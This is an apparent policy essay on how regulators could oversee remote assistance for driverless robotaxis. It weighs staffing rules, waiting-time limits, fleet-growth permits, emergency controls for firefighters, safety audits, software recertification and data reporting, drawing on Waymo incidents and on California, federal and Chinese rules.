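A set ratio of agents to cars would have been expensive. In February, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, which gave about 400,000 rides a week. At an assumed $30 an hour, those agents cost about 90 cents a ride. One agent for every five cars would mean 600 on duty, at $7.56 a ride, and one for every three would mean 1,000, at $12.60. The real cost would be lower, because not every car is on the road around the clock.

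Either ratio would probably have prevented the queue during the San Francisco blackout. But in the worked example of that queue, 108 agents were enough, or one for every 28 cars. A one-to-five rule would require more than five times as many, and most would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day, so keeping them alert would again be a problem.

The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how often vehicles need help. This is a good objection, because a fleet whose cars rarely need advice would have to employ as many people per car as one whose cars need it on every street.

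A limit on waiting time would avoid this. For example, a regulator could require agents to answer 95% of requests within 30 seconds, even in a drill with several times the usual number of requests. The company could comply by hiring people, improving its software or running fewer cars. It would also have to show the regulator how often its cars send requests for help, information that all seven companies refused to give Markey.

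### Location, licences and latency

When Senator Markey published his findings on remote staff, he promised a federal bill to regulate their work. It would set standards for where they work, their qualifications and the delay between them and the vehicle, and would require companies to report on their operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The outline includes no staffing ratio. Markey does not appear to have introduced the bill by early December, weeks before this Congress ends. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, he accepts that remote staff may be "an important redundancy mechanism" (Markey, 2026), so he aims to regulate the work rather than end it.

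A rule on where remote staff work would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, because the agent was in Michigan. It could still make staff easier for American investigators to question. Waymo, which has half its remote assistants in the Philippines, would bear most of the cost.

California's final law requires only remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The March version would have covered anyone who advised a vehicle. The change narrows the law considerably, because Waymo says it has never used remote driving. A July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance classed giving a vehicle "revised goals or tasks" as remote assistance, so an agent who proposes a new route could probably stay in Manila. A House bill on driverless lorries would apply the location rule to remote assistants too, according to Hoodline's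 *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026).

A driving licence doesn't show that a remote agent can read a school bus's signals on a screen. Requiring one can also exclude capable people. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that a few of Motional's remote staff have no licence because a physical disability prevents them from getting one. A better qualification would test agents on the task itself, using pictures of school buses at odd angles, in poor light, and with other traffic driving past.

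None of the incidents in San Francisco, Wuhan or Austin clearly resulted from transmission delay. A limit on that delay makes most sense for remote driving. For remote assistance, regulators could limit the age of the image an agent relies on to answer a car's request. A moving car would have to ask again if that image was more than two seconds old. This would address delays from agents who take too long to answer as well as from slow networks, although agents would receive more requests.

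A second opinion is the most direct protection against a wrong answer. Suppose an agent wrongly clears a car to pass a bus once in 1,000 requests. If two agents erred independently, both would be wrong once in a million. But they would see the same picture and read the same ambiguous question, so the real improvement would be smaller. Confirmation also takes time, and confirmation checks overloaded Waymo's agents in San Francisco. A company should therefore reserve second opinions for cases where a wrong "go" could kill somebody and the car can wait without blocking anyone.

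### Reserves and permits that grow with the fleet

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, argued in the Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The backup could be a second centre with its own power and network, or trained people the company can call in.

During the San Francisco blackout, the agents were still working but could not keep up. An unstaffed duplicate centre would not have helped, but in the worked example 38 more agents would have been enough. Keeping 38 agents on standby around the clock would cost about 48 cents a ride at the same assumed wage. Calling them in when needed would be cheaper. There would have been time to do that in the hours before the backlog formed, but an earthquake would not leave enough time.

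SB 1246 requires enough "communications capacity" for the largest number of remote sessions that could happen at once. If regulators read this as a rule about phone lines and data links, a company could comply and still have nobody free to answer.

Cummings and Koopman both want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. The blackout example shows why fleet size needs a separate rule. With 70 agents and the more difficult evening conditions, about 460 cars could have crossed the area with almost no queue, but in a fleet of 800, 335 cars would have been stopped in a queue. The software and the agents are the same in both cases, so a company could run a good service for years and then fail because it added cars.

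A city's permit could let a company expand its fleet in steps, for instance to 250, 500 and 1,000 cars. Before each step, the company would have to show in a drill that the streets stay clear when the network fails or requests suddenly multiply. Such a drill would probably have exposed the problem with Waymo's check at dark traffic signals, which the company introduced when its fleet was much smaller.

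Any threshold is arbitrary, and 249 badly run cars can still block a fire station. Slower growth also means more injuries if the cars do cause fewer than the drivers they replace. A flat cap, like the one in the failed Washington bill, is worse in this respect because it gives a company no reward for preparing better, though it does limit the size of a mass failure.

### When the connection fails

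Remote staff, however many there are, cannot help a car that cannot contact them. China is addressing this with a mandatory safety standard for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. LexisNexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) reports that the industry ministry published the draft on 17 June and took comments for one week. The authorities approved the final standard, GB 44721—2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to ITHome's *我国首部 L3/L4 智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求强制性国标正式发布，2027 年 7 月起实施* (2026). It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024.

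According to iFeng, the June draft required an ADS to respond reasonably using its own onboard systems, without relying on remote staff, if communication became unstable or remote assistance failed. The ministry's summary of the final standard covers when and how a vehicle must seek a minimal risk condition but does not mention lost connections, so it is unclear whether the standard kept that rule in the same form.

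If a lost connection stopped the cars in Wuhan, this rule might have got the passenger on the elevated road to the shoulder nearly two hours sooner. The rule would also help in an overload if a slow answer counted as failed assistance. A car that had waited a minute at a dark junction would then have to get out of the way.

The companies that answered Markey often said their vehicles pull off the road when staff cannot respond in time. His office points out that this assumes the car can do so without advice. The car may have requested help because its software could not interpret the road. A car that moves after misreading the road can be more dangerous than one that stands still, so this fallback needs to be tested on different kinds of road with the connection deliberately cut.

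China's standard at least includes a way to run such tests. Inspectors check the company's safety management and safety file, and then an outside laboratory tests the system on a track, on roads and in simulation. The benchmark is a competent, attentive driver. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) lists a Baidu subsidiary among the standard's drafters. That is normal for a technical standard, and Baidu knows more than most about what went wrong in Wuhan, but it also had an interest in rules its cars could already meet.

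### Letting a firefighter move the car

NHTSA wrote to developers in July 2026 that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Legal 500. The March version of SB 1246 would have required every driverless commercial vehicle to have an emergency steering wheel that firefighters, police and tow crews could reach. Companies would have had five minutes to move a car that could still drive and 30 minutes to move one that needed a tow.

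The final law depends much more on remote staff. If a commercial vehicle has no manual controls, staff must be able to move it as an official directs, switch it off and keep it still, or put it in neutral so that responders can push it. This gives the firefighter some authority, but only after staff answer the call, and Waymo's hotline was overloaded during the blackout. Putting the vehicle in neutral is also of limited use on a steep San Francisco street.

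A physical control in the car would work without a network connection or an available agent. It would add equipment to vehicles like the Zoox and the Cybercab, whose makers deliberately left out the steering wheel, and thieves or vandals might learn to use it. A lock that opens with the fire department's key would reduce that risk, as would limiting the car to walking pace, which is enough to clear a fire station exit. Crews would still need regular practice with the control.

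The bill first required local technicians to arrive within 10 minutes. The industry replied that parts of California's highways have more than 60 miles between exits and that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes. The amended version allowed 20 minutes and required companies to meet that limit 90% of the time. Under the final law, the company must send somebody immediately, and the DMV has until July 2028 to publish guidelines on reasonable arrival times. The industry was right about remote highways, but separate limits for cities and highways would have answered that objection.

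The law gives cities some authority by letting them sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle. But the penalty applies only if the vehicle blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes, so Waymo would have owed nothing for the car that held up an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes.

Maxwell (2026) reports in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a federal bill after similar incidents. It would require standard emergency guides and a 24-hour hotline, and would give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how vehicles support responders. Legal 500 does not expect this Congress to act on it. The minimum standards matter more than the guides, because responders can follow a guide perfectly and still be unable to move the car.

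### Safety cases and outside audits

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles. Koopman led the work on it. A company following the standard writes a safety case, which breaks a broad claim of safety into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. An assessor independent of the developers then looks for gaps in the case. The standard does not set a driving test or a maximum crash rate.

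For instance, a company might claim that its cars can safely wait at a dark junction for an agent's confirmation, citing evidence that agents answer within seconds. An assessor should ask what happens when hundreds of cars request confirmation at once. UL 4600 also calls for companies to choose measurements that will show when a claim stops being true. In this case, the company would measure waiting time. A rise at five o'clock on the day of the blackout would have shown managers that their claim no longer held.

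A safety case takes a lot of expert time, and the company writes it about its own product. In 2006, an explosion aboard a British Nimrod military aircraft killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was badly flawed, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. To prevent this, an assessor needs access to raw data and the authority to reject the safety case, which an executive's signature does not provide.

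TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's remote assistance only compared the company's practices with industry guidance. An audit like that can reveal missing training or poor procedures, but not how often agents give wrong answers.

Auditors could estimate how often requests get wrong answers by drawing past requests at random and having other people answer them. If they checked 1,000 answers and found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 0.3%. If every Waymo ride led to one request, that would still allow up to 1,200 wrong answers a week. Most would do no harm, so auditors should take much larger samples of the dangerous questions, such as those about school buses and closed roads. They should also send their findings to both the regulator and the company that pays them.

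### Certifying the software again after an update

A software release introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, so a check before that release might have prevented it. Under a recertification rule, a company would have to show that a changed ADS still meets the safety requirements before the whole fleet receives it. Countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules already require something similar. Manufacturers there must work out whether an update affects anything the authorities approved and, if so, apply to extend the approval.

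American regulators cannot recertify an automated driving system because no federal standard sets how well one must drive. In its September strategy, the Department of Transportation promises a first step towards such a standard. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggests starting with a test of high-risk traffic rules, those for school buses, stop signs, red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. He accepts that passing would not prove a vehicle safe. But the test would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road, and if a vehicle later failed in service, NHTSA would have firmer grounds for a recall.

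The worst drawback of recertification is that it can delay a useful repair. Waymo began installing its school-bus fix on 5 November 2025. If the company had first needed an approval that took 60 days, the cars would have kept the fault until January. At Austin's earlier average of 1.5 violations a week, that could have meant about a dozen more illegal passes, or somewhat fewer with the school holidays. A sensible rule would let companies release urgent repairs at once, with review afterwards, but require prior approval for new abilities or broad changes to prediction and planning.

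Companies might then label every release an urgent repair. Regulators could discourage this by testing each release within days on a set of scenes kept private so that engineers cannot tune the software to pass. These tests could not replace monitoring after the release.

### Deciding in advance when to stand down

When Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep away from schools at certain hours, Waymo had no fixed rule to apply, so it made the decision itself. Koopman asks what criteria should govern such decisions and whether people outside the company should take part. He suggests something like the points system for human drivers, under which repeated dangerous violations would force the company to stop operating or to remove the situation where they occurred from its operational design domain.

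A narrow rule could bar the fleet from areas near schools at pick-up and drop-off times after three confirmed passes of stopped school buses within 30 days. The restriction would last until the company had fixed the fault and its vehicles had completed an agreed number of encounters with stopped school buses without a failure. In Austin, where there were 1.5 violations a week, this rule would have taken effect after about two weeks and prevented most later violations. On freeways, a rule triggered by two incursions into closed lanes could have prevented up to nine of the eleven that Waymo recorded between 1 October and 9 November.

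The condition for restarting service matters as much as the trigger for stopping it. According to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*, Waymo's chief safety officer told senators in February 2026 that the company was working with the Austin district to collect data on different lighting patterns. This work was useful, but it came about three months after the November repair, and the cars had kept driving near schools in the meantime. Koopman counts two failed fixes by then.

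A fixed count, though, treats a large fleet more harshly than a small one that is equally safe. Suppose the software passes one stopped bus in every 10,000 it meets. A fleet that meets 100 buses a day has about a 0.4% chance of three violations in a month, while one that meets 1,000 a day has a 58% chance and would have to stand down repeatedly. A trigger should therefore combine a rate per encounter with a stricter limit for the most dangerous events.

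The rate needs an agreed benchmark, but none exists. Waymo says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, while Koopman roughly estimates that they do perhaps ten times worse. A stand-down rule would at least force the company and the regulator to agree on how to measure the rate before the next fault appears.

A company might also put less effort into finding violations if each one it finds brings it closer to a restriction, so it helps to have outsiders detect them too. Many of the known cases come from Austin, in large part because its buses carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, the reports depended on somebody happening to see the car.

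The same method would work for an overloaded remote centre. If the average wait for an agent passed one minute, the company would have to immediately stop taking new rides and begin parking its cars. On the evening of the blackout, this rule could have stopped new rides up to 55 minutes earlier.

### Evidence that companies can't keep back

The AV Safety Data Act would require companies to report their mileage, unplanned stops and injuries, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Mullin introduced it in the House in July 2025, and Markey introduced it in the Senate in January 2026. The act would let outsiders calculate crash rates for fleets other than Waymo's and add stops like those in San Francisco to the federal record. The main drawback for companies is that competitors would see the data.

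California's final law requires companies to send the DMV quarterly records of blocked roads, crashes and technicians' response times. The DMV must publish a summary for each company. The March version would also have required monthly figures on how often remote staff had exercised control, but the official digest of the final law does not mention this requirement.

Investigators need the complete recording of a crash, from before the first impact until somebody removes the car, backed by a penalty for concealing any of it, as in Britain's law. Totals would not have exposed the missing part of Cruise's video.

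### Four failures and the safeguards against them

For each failure, the table lists the safeguard most likely to help and a weaker measure that a company could adopt without giving anyone much more control.

| Failure | Safeguard most likely to help | What it gives, and to whom | Weaker substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong human answer | A second agent confirms any dangerous "go" while the car waits in a safe place, and auditors sample past answers | The second agent gets time to disagree, and the regulator gets an error rate | A licence rule, or a named supervisor who never sees the request |
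| An overloaded remote centre | A waiting-time limit that drills have tested, an automatic halt to new rides, and cars that can clear the road unaided | Managers get an early warning they must act on, and firefighters get a clear road or a control they can use | Spare phone lines with nobody to answer them |
| A repair that does not hold | A stand-down trigger and a restart test, both fixed in advance | The regulator gets authority before the next incident, and engineers get time to find other causes | A signed statement that the fault is fixed |
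| Withheld evidence | Complete recordings, mileage and stop counts, with penalties for concealment | Investigators get information that the company did not select | A named contact who can decline to answer |
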